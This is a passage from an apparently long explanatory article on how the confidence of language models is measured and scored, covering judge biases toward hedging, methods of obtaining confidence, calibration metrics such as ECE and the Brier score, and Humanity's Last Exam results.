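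Nine people, also given references, graded 100 of the factual answers. They were about as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain and confident ones (87.3%). This small sample suggests that people can ignore tone when they have references, but it is weak evidence about Arena's voters, who don't have them.

The five judges are all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more robust, but later work still treats the problem as real. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score job interview answers in confident and hedged styles. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, about 20% lower, and every model tested showed the gap. Three methods reduced the bias overall, but some models stayed biased or became more biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes "assertiveness", a preference for strongly confident answers over hedged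 ones, in its benchmark of judge biases.

### Where hedges earn higher marks

Preference scores can also be biased toward hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined VLFeedback, a widely used collection of responses about images that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, had rated. Among pairs of responses with similar word counts, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones (2,664 versus 1,794). Developers use such ratings to train models, so those models can learn the same bias.

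Those counts alone can't show that hedging itself made GPT-4V prefer a response, because a cautious description of an image may also contain fewer mistakes. But the same study reports that judges can favor wordier and more hedged responses even when the visual content is the same. Some hedges may also be useful. Forms of "suggest" were 1.71 times as common in preferred responses, and a sentence like "the long shadows suggest late afternoon" adds an inference as well as a qualification.

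The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement between these results. A judge with an answer key has to decide whether a short answer is right, and "I'm not sure" can look like a failure to answer. A judge rating a description doesn't have to make that decision, and may read careful wording as a sign of quality. The judges also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the tasks or the judges caused the disagreement.

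### WildBench's ten-point scale

Grading instructions can penalize doubt even if the judge has no bias. WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks reviewed by Kalai and colleagues that doesn't use binary grading, has LLM judges score responses on a ten-point scale. A 3 or 4 means the response is poor and doesn't help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way. A 5 or 6 means the response is fair but has some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. A response that admits doubt and is judged unhelpful could therefore score lower than one that contains hallucinations.

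A bare "I don't know" fits the description for a score of 3 or 4, so it may rank below a response that makes something up. Suppose it scores 3.5, a response with a false claim scores 5.5 and a good response scores 8. If we rescale these scores to match the accuracy scale, with abstaining at 0 and the good response at 1, the response with the false claim scores about 0.44. A model would gain nothing under accuracy scoring from a guess that was certain to be wrong, but here it would gain two points out of ten.

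According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's guidelines for its own models use the opposite order and rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Which order is better depends on the request. Someone who asks for a two-page business plan may well prefer a draft with one wrong figure to a refusal. But if the request is for a single fact and the response gets it wrong, the response hardly seems "fair", and a sensible judge might score it below 5.

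### How much a hedge tells the reader

The case against these metrics depends on hedges carrying information, and often they carry little. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedges that models used without being asked to. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a reader has some reason to trust hedged answers less. But the wording scored only 0.56 for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

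Some hedges are empty, and a voter who ignores them or prefers a direct answer doesn't lose much. One test item in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* contains an answer with doubt about whether 53 is the first prime number after 50, which a model can easily check. Another answer includes a disclaimer that it isn't definitive about who a television character's boyfriend is, then gives his full name and the actor who played him, so a reader can't tell which part is in doubt. Arena defends some influence of style on similar grounds, since communicating effectively is part of a chatbot's job.

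More specific doubt would be harder to dismiss. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out essential information, such as which person or place the user meant. A model that answers such a question has to choose a meaning, and 52.0% of the answers were wrong. Stating the choice, as in "if you mean the one in Ohio", would let the user catch a wrong one at once. Of 471 answers to such questions, only 27 stated an assumption like this or pointed out the missing information first.

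## How a model's confidence is obtained

To check whether the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, researchers first need a confidence for each answer. They can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer, ask the model to state it, infer it from how consistently the model answers when asked repeatedly, or train a small program to estimate it. These methods often give different figures for the same answer, so a model can look well calibrated by one method and overconfident by another.

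Researchers often compare the methods by discrimination, using a score called AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level.

### The probability of the answer's words

On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can label the options A to D and read the probability that the model gives each letter as its next token. This takes one run and no extra text. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of exams. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

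When a question has no listed options, an answer's probability is harder to interpret because it is split among different wordings of that answer. Longer answers also get lower probabilities, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Twenty tokens at 90% each come to about 12%. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but the result still depends on how predictable the wording is. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false claim in which every word fits naturally.

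Even the letter probabilities have become less useful. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20 open models on scientific questions. Many of the models that had been further trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also put nearly all the probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept some on the other options. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but they had no access to the training details.

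### Asking whether an answer is true

P(True) avoids the problem of wording by having the model judge an answer it has already given. The evaluator shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and takes the probability the model assigns to "A" as the confidence. This requires a second short run and access to token probabilities.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and found that, without worked examples, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples in the prompt, it became reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also improved its judgments of short answers, but helped less with computer programs and worked math solutions.

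A related measure, P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability a model gives that it knows the answer, before it proposes one. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the target was two thirds. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict these targets. P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On predicting the last word of a passage, its AUROC was only 0.606, but this rose to 0.853 once the training included that task. A developer can use P(IK) to decide which questions to send elsewhere before the model generates an answer. But P(IK) can also be high when the model is just likely to be right by chance. For example, a model asked for a non-prime whole number up to 100 will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks at random.

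Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, treats neither measure as a probability of being correct until someone has rescaled it using questions with known answers. That rescaling may not carry over to other questions. Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another to decide which answers to give at a 75% threshold. This method scored worse than instructing the model to reply with either an answer or "I abstain".

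### Asking for a percentage

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the stated percentages were often better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, estimated from ten sampled answers. On science questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.256 with the sampled probabilities and 0.234 when it gave one answer and a percentage. The error fell to 0.065 when they asked for four guesses with a probability for each and used the most likely one. Considering alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people.

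Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results. The models they tested mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as people do. GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUROC of just 0.627. On one set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was therefore only 0.064, but its confidence was no help in finding the wrong answers.

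Newer models can do much better, at least on easy material. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two model families on 100 trivia questions. Models do worse on mathematics. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), two small models from 2025, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.638 and 0.584.

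The wording of the request also affects the stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues asked about the same fixed answers using differently worded but equivalent prompts, and the stated confidence changed by four to eight percentage points on average. If a user accepted only answers with a stated confidence above 80%, the change in wording would have changed the decision on 4% to 9% of the answers.

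Changing the form of the request can have a larger effect. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels and as a decision to answer or pass. The three measures barely correlated. In the answer-or-pass version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned 0. At 90% confidence, answering earns 0.7 points on average, so it is better than passing. Yet when the models had stated confidence of 90% or more, they passed 27% of the time.

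### Converting hedges into numbers

If a model is asked to express its confidence in words instead of a percentage, the evaluator must convert those words to a probability. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They assigned each phrase a probability based either on a survey of 123 people or on how often answers with that phrase were correct on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4 on science questions, the calibration error was 0.148 with the survey-based probabilities and 0.028 with those based on correct answers. The model evidently used the phrases differently from the people in the survey.

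Fitting the values requires questions with known answers, and the fitted values may not suit another subject or model. A fixed value also hides disagreement among readers about how much confidence a hedge expresses, so *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gives each hedge a distribution of values instead. Neither approach helps much if the hedges are uninformative, as the unprompted ones in *Wrong with Confidence* mostly were.

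### Sampling several answers

If a model gives a different date each time someone asks for a person's birthday, any one of those answers is probably wrong. The simplest way to measure confidence from this consistency is to ask a question several times and take the share of answers that agree. Xiong and colleagues did this with five answers from GPT-3.5. On grade-school math, AUROC rose to 0.927, from 0.548 when the model stated its confidence once as a percentage. On professional law questions, it rose only from 0.522 to 0.656.

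Counting agreement is easy when answers are numbers or letters, but sentences can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question, and another language model checks this. If P(c) is the probability of group c, then:

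semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The full version adds up the probabilities of the sentences in each group. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers. It worked about as well.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" gives the example of asking a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes named KRAS G12D. Suppose that out of ten answers, all worded differently, six mean G12C and four mean G12D. The semantic entropy, computed from these shares, is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant G12C, and about 2.3 if each meant something different. A method that compared exact wording would give 2.3 in all three cases. Semantic entropy is better suited to ranking answers than to checking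 calibration, because it isn't a probability of being right. The share of answers with the most common meaning, here 60%, can serve as a confidence.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. It required generating ten answers per question and comparing them with each other. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave a television service's launch date as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", it put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

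A more serious weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues designed to catch arbitrary errors, can't detect a misconception the model learned in training. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three further samples all agreed with the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

### Reading internal activity

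As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. A probe is a small program, often just a weighted sum, that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model will be right. Training a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers. Once trained, it takes little compute to run, since it can work from the question alone.

Probes can pick up information that a model's stated confidence leaves out. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. On questions where that confidence was near chance, probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8.

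It is harder to establish what a probe has detected. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and compared them with a simple classifier that was given only the words of the question. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, probes on the early layers where the signal first appeared did no better than the classifier. These probes may have learned only which questions look hard, and nothing about the model's knowledge.

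### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what a model learns when it is trained to estimate its own accuracy. They gave ten small open models multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and arithmetic, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the correct option for each question. They then trained a probe, together with a small set of added weights inside the model, to predict that probability before the model answered. The test questions came from different topics than the training questions.

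Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Some of that gain may come from using a probe instead of a stated percentage, but the improvement held for every model and dataset.

Yax and colleagues then asked whether the estimates followed accuracy or merely consistency, which they defined as:

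consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Consistency is 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. It can be high even when the model's chance of being right is low. If a model puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others, its chance of being right is 1% but its consistency is about 0.88.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the estimates from one of the models (Qwen3.5-9B) correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.99). On medicine, where the test topics were less familiar, its estimates correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model kept picking the same wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing.

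The same pattern appeared when the researchers tested models on other subjects. Models trained on arithmetic gave confidence estimates that followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the estimates followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

Yax and colleagues' explanation is that a model can learn how often it is right on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could, but has no such record on unfamiliar ones. There, it can rely only on how strongly it favors one answer, and it can favor a false answer as strongly as a true one. If so, this kind of training will not teach a model to notice the errors it makes consistently on unfamiliar subjects. The experiment covered only small, compressed models that answered without written reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

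### Comparisons on reasoning models

Repeated sampling looked like the best choice in 2023 and 2024, but the case for it is weaker with reasoning models. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models on 17 tasks. They compared stated percentages, agreement between samples and a simple average of the two. These are the AUROCs:

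| Subject | One stated percentage | Stated percentages, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Combining agreement between samples with the model's stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Needing fewer samples matters because a reasoning model works through the whole problem for each one, which takes a lot of compute. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so the stated percentages add finer distinctions. Del and colleagues also suggest that a reasoning model may already consider and reject several answers within one run, in which case further samples would add less information.

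Other studies favor sampling. Müller and colleagues found that only agreement between final answers was well calibrated, and that stated percentages were unrelated to accuracy in models without long reasoning. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* also found agreement the most informative signal, though it took about ten times as much compute. These results conflict with Del and colleagues' findings less than they seem to. The Qwen2.5 models in the second study stated 90% or more on most questions, so their stated confidence varied little, and Müller and colleagues measured calibration, while Del and colleagues measured discrimination.

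Perhaps no method is good enough for very hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on GPT-4.1 mini. On competition mathematics, where the model got almost nothing right, it gave a readable confidence percentage for only 3 of 50 problems, and those three averaged 92%. On graduate-level science questions, agreement did slightly better than the other two methods, but 50 questions were too few to rank them reliably.

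### Why the methods disagree

The methods measure different things. Word probabilities and stated percentages both depend partly on how the model tends to word things, while agreement measures whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly. The model estimates P(True) after seeing a proposed answer, so a flaw in that answer can affect the estimate. It estimates P(IK) before seeing a proposed answer, using only the question.

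*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites some evidence from Miao and Ungar that a model has separate internal signals for whether an answer is likely to be right and for the confidence it will state. The two signals were orthogonal, so one can change without the other.

Closed models limit the choice of method. A probe needs the model's internals, which companies selling access to closed models don't normally provide. Much of the evidence on probes therefore comes from small open models and may not hold for the systems most people use. Access to token probabilities depends on the provider and can change over time. GPT-4 did not provide them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time their paper was published. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) computes P(True) by requesting the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens and finding "A"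 among them. If token probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can ask the true-or-false question many times and count the replies, or use percentages, hedges and sampling instead.

### Long answers

A confidence score for a long answer can refer to different things, such as each claim or the whole text. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%. A model that attaches "95%" to the whole biography could be well calibrated about the individual claims but badly overconfident about the text. Word probabilities are no clearer, because they mix the words that carry the reasoning with filler, as *Confidence over Time* (2026) points out.

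To estimate confidence in each claim of a longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Sampling the whole biography again wouldn't give comparable answers, since a second biography may discuss the person's career where the first discussed their family. The method found false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true, but it took many extra runs for a single paragraph.

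Asking the model for a percentage beside each claim takes much less computation but may not work as well. Meyer and colleagues checked 100 biography claims with such percentages and found only a modest difference in confidence between claims supported by sources and those contradicted by them.

Length alone is less of an obstacle to measuring confidence by agreement between responses. In the study by Müller and colleagues, reasoning models wrote about 4,200 tokens per response on the hardest science questions, but agreement stayed well calibrated because every response ended in one answer that a program could compare with the others.

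### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, a model may have to answer before it has all the facts. In a guessing game, for example, a player may name the right person after two clues that fit a dozen people. Under P(True), the model judges only whether the guess is correct. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) proposes asking the model whether the information so far is enough to rule out every other answer.

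Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, raise a harder problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) separates confidence in a step from confidence in the whole task, and notes that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration overall. Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and an agent reports 90% confidence in each. The agent is perfectly calibrated about the steps, but the task succeeds 90% of the time if the failures always happen together and 80% of the time if they never do.

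*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several ways to combine an agent's confidence in each step into one figure for the whole task, including multiplying the probabilities, taking the lowest, averaging them or using only the last. For a ten-step task with an early step at 60% and the rest at 99%, these give about 55%, 60%, 95% and 99%. Multiplying gives too low a figure if the agent can notice and repair a failed step. All four figures are too high if the agent misunderstood the request, because it may then carry out every step correctly and still deliver the wrong thing. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates the chance of success from patterns of confidence across the whole run instead of using a fixed rule.

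Sampling is also less practical for agents. A developer can easily ask a chatbot for the same birthday ten times to see whether the answers agree, but can't have an agent book the same flight ten times except in a simulation.

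## Scoring stated confidence

Whichever method supplies the confidence, an evaluator knows how sure the model was of each answer and whether the answer was right. Several scores can be calculated from this data, and a small example is enough to compare them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 69%.

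### Gaps between confidence and accuracy

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes it as a bar plot and credits it to Murphy and Winkler (1977). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and draws a bar for each bin, whose height is the share of its answers that are correct. If calibration were perfect, the top of every bar would lie on the diagonal from 0% to 100%.

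The example has two bars. The bar at 60% confidence is 60% high, so it reaches the diagonal. The bar at 90% confidence is 75% high, 15 points below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident there. A bar above the diagonal would mean the model was underconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In the form that *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) uses:

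ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. The example gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, so the model's confidence is off by nine percentage points on average.

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap, averages the squares, and takes the square root. The example gives √(0.6 × 0.15²), or 0.116. RMS error is never smaller than ECE on the same groups, and it exceeds ECE when the miscalibration is concentrated in a few of them. Models therefore tend to look worse in a benchmark that reports RMS error than in a paper that reports ECE, even if they behave identically.

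### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 0.45 + 12.15 + 3.84 + 5.76 = 22.2, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.222. More than half of the total comes from the 15 wrong answers at 90%. A model that stated 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

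One can split the Brier score into three parts, with the answers grouped by stated confidence:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, or the square of the RMS error. The name is misleading, since lower is better. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 69%, so it is higher when a model puts its better and worse answers in different groups. Here it is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054. Uncertainty is accuracy times the error rate, 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139, and does not depend on the stated confidence.

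The sum is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.2220, as before. Resolution would reach its maximum, which equals uncertainty, if one group held all the right answers and the other all the wrong ones. This model's resolution is about 2.5% of that maximum.

The Brier score is a poor way to compare the confidence of two models with different accuracy, because uncertainty makes up most of the score. A model that is right 95% of the time and assigns 95% confidence to every answer scores 0.0475. That is much better than the score of the model in the example, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

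### Ranking the answers

Researchers compare methods of obtaining confidence by their AUROC, a discrimination score calculated by pairing every right answer with every wrong one. The example has 69 × 31 = 2,139 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs and the wrong answer does in 360. The other 1,059 are ties, which count half. AUROC is therefore (720 + 529.5)/2,139, or about 0.58, only a little better than chance.

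Even that may be too generous, because if the model were equally accurate at both confidence levels, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine.

AUROC depends only on the order of the answers. Replacing 90% and 60% with 2% and 1% would leave it unchanged.

### Stating 69% every time

Suppose the model instead states 69% confidence for each of the same 100 answers. The answers form one group, with 69% confidence and 69% accuracy, so ECE falls to 0. The Brier score also improves, to 0.214. AUROC falls to 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

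A model that answers 69% of a test's questions correctly can reach perfect calibration by stating 69% confidence in every answer. To do this, it only needs to know how often it is right on that test. But it discards the differences in confidence between answers, which are the only information a user could use to decide which answers to check first. On a harder test, 69% would be too high.

A better repair is to keep the two groups and change "90%" to "75%". The table compares the three versions and includes the log score, which the next part explains. Lower is better in every column except AUROC.

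| Stated confidence | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.09 | 0.116 | 0.222 | 0.662 | 0.58 |
| 69% always | 0 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 0.50 |
| 75% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.607 | 0.58 |

ECE is the same for the second and third versions, and AUROC is the same for the first and third. The Brier score puts all three in a sensible order. It ranks the flat 69% above the original because flattening removes 0.0135 of reliability error and loses only 0.0054 of resolution. But a user with time to check 40 answers might prefer the overconfident original, because it indicates which 40 to check.

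### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, like the average logarithm behind perplexity, so a model can't expect to gain by stating a probability it doesn't believe. The proof is short. Suppose the model believes its answer has probability p of being right, and states q. If it is right the penalty is (1 − q)², and if it is wrong the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

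p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so stating p gives the lowest expected penalty.

The squaring is essential because a penalty equal to the plain difference between confidence and result would reward exaggeration whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong. If an answer had a 70% chance of being right, a model that stated 70% confidence would have an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while one that stated 100% would have an expected penalty of only 0.3.

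The log score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme confidence. For a wrong answer, raising the stated confidence from 99% to 99.9% increases the Brier penalty only from 0.98 to 0.998, but increases the log penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. At 100% the log penalty is infinite.

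The log score is awkward to use with language models because they often state 100% confidence. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 stated 100% on every grade-school math problem and got 6.4% of them wrong, which would give it a Brier score of 0.064 but an infinite log score. An evaluator can cap the stated confidence at, say, 99%, but the choice of cap affects the result. The log score makes most sense when a wrong answer given as certain is much worse than one given as nearly certain.

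### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate would change if a user discarded the answers a model is least sure of. The evaluator ranks the answers by confidence, keeps those above a cutoff, and records coverage (the share of answers kept) and risk (the share of kept answers that are wrong). Lowering the cutoff step by step traces the curve.

In the example, keeping only the 90% answers gives 60% coverage and 25% risk, while keeping every answer gives 100% coverage and 31% risk. If the model states 69% confidence for every answer, there is no basis for choosing which to keep, so the expected risk is 31% at any coverage. A perfect ranking would put all the right answers first, so risk would be zero up to 69% coverage and then rise to 31% at full coverage.

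The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. If the order within each confidence group is random, the area is about 0.26 for the example, 0.31 for the flat version and 0.05 for a perfect ranking. Like the Brier score, the area depends on accuracy as well as confidence. A model with 80% accuracy and no discrimination would have a risk of 20% throughout, which is lower than the example's risk at every coverage. The curve also doesn't reveal overconfidence, because it depends only on the ranking. The curve is useful to someone who can choose a cutoff from past results, but someone who has to take a stated 90% literally needs calibration as well.

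### Where ECE goes wrong

The flat 69% is one way to improve ECE without knowing more. ECE has other defects, and several of them come from the groups.

If 30 of the 40 answers at 60% had been right instead of 24, the model would have been 15 points underconfident in that group and 15 points overconfident in the other, for an ECE of 0.15. But an evaluator who put all 100 answers in one group would compare an average confidence of 78% with an accuracy of 75% and report an ECE of 0.03. The choice of groups makes a fivefold difference here because the opposite errors cancel out when the groups are combined.

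Smaller groups prevent this kind of cancellation but not others. If a model's stated confidence is 80% on every question, and it gets all its arithmetic questions right but only 60% of its law questions, its ECE on an equal mix of the two is zero, however finely the evaluator divides the confidence scale. To detect this error, the evaluator must score each subject separately.

Chance also raises ECE when groups are small. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 70% confidence gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. On average, its accuracy in such a group will be 11 points away from 70%. ECE counts gaps in either direction as positive, so these chance gaps don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model that spread 100 answers evenly over ten groups would have an ECE of about 0.1, slightly worse than the overconfident model in the example. With 1,000 answers at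 70%, the average gap shrinks to about one point.

The example doesn't have this problem, because its groups are larger and the gap is wide. A model calibrated at 90% would get 45 or fewer right out of 60 less than once in 1,000 tests.

ECE can also jump when stated confidence changes by too little for a user to notice. If a model states 50% confidence on 100 answers and gets half of them right, its ECE is 0. If it instead stated 49.9% on the right answers and 50.1% on the wrong ones, and the boundary between two confidence groups fell at 50%, its ECE would be 0.501. The Brier score would rise only from 0.250 to 0.251.

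### Equal groups and smoothing

The simplest fix is to change how answers are grouped. Equal-width groups cover equal stretches of the confidence scale, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Language models tend to state confidence of 80% or more, so most of these groups would be nearly empty and one or two would hold almost all the answers. Equal-sized groups contain the same number of answers, so no bar depends on only a handful. Equal-sized groups work less well when a model states only a few round numbers. If half its answers are at 95%, the evaluator has to split identical values between groups arbitrarily. Making one group for each stated value, as in the example, is then more natural.

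Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE uses no bin boundaries. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that it instead smooths the residuals, meaning the result minus the confidence for each answer. At each point on the confidence scale, the metric adds up the residuals, using a bell curve to give less weight to answers whose confidence is further from that point. It then averages the absolute value of this sum over the scale. Any weight that would fall below 0% or above 100% is reflected back into the scale.

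Błasiok and Nakkiran require the width of the bell curve, or bandwidth, to equal the resulting error, so the evaluator doesn't have to make a choice as arbitrary as the width of a group. A computer finds that value quickly by trial, and resampling the answers gives a margin of error.

In the original example, smooth ECE is 0.09, the same as ordinary ECE. In the altered example with opposite errors, it is about 0.12, so it captures most of the 0.15 that is missed when using a single group. According to the review, a different metric has the same name. It smooths the results instead of the residuals and uses a fixed bandwidth of 0.01, so two papers that report "smooth ECE" may have measured different things.

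*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) instead adds a little random noise to each confidence, on the log-odds scale, before computing ECE, so small changes in confidence no longer cause large jumps in ECE. The paper proves that the estimate approaches its true value as the number of answers n grows, with an average error at most on the order of 1/√(nσ), where σ is the scale of the noise. The evaluator still has to choose σ, which the paper compares to choosing a bandwidth.

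These repairs may change less in practice than the constructed examples suggest. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), a statistics paper, compares a smoothed reliability diagram of its own method with an ordinary one, and the two mostly agree, though this is only one comparison on a different kind of prediction. I expect grouping to matter most on short tests and for models with errors in both directions.

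The flat 69% also has a smooth ECE of 0, so smoothing doesn't help with it. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) addresses this by plotting calibration together with sharpness, which is related to resolution. On image classifiers, it found that smooth ECE plots revealed problems with one questionable method of adjusting confidence, but made two standard methods much harder to compare because they left out sharpness. The same reasoning applies to language models, and is a reason to publish a proper score alongside any calibration error. The Brier score with its three parts is the most informative figure in the worked example, since it includes the RMS error and also shows how much resolution a model loses by flattening its confidence.

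### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) is the best-known benchmark that publishes a calibration error for each model. Each model is instructed to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, extracts the answer and the confidence and checks the answer against the key. If it finds no confidence, it records 100%, so a model that doesn't state a confidence looks more overconfident. HLE reports the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error in percentage points.

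The eight models in the paper's main table, from 2024 and early 2025, did very badly:

| Model | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88 | 4.6% |
| Grok 2 | 87 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 4.1% |
| o1 | 83 | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 82 | 6.6% |
| o3-mini (text only) | 80 | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 73 | 8.5% |

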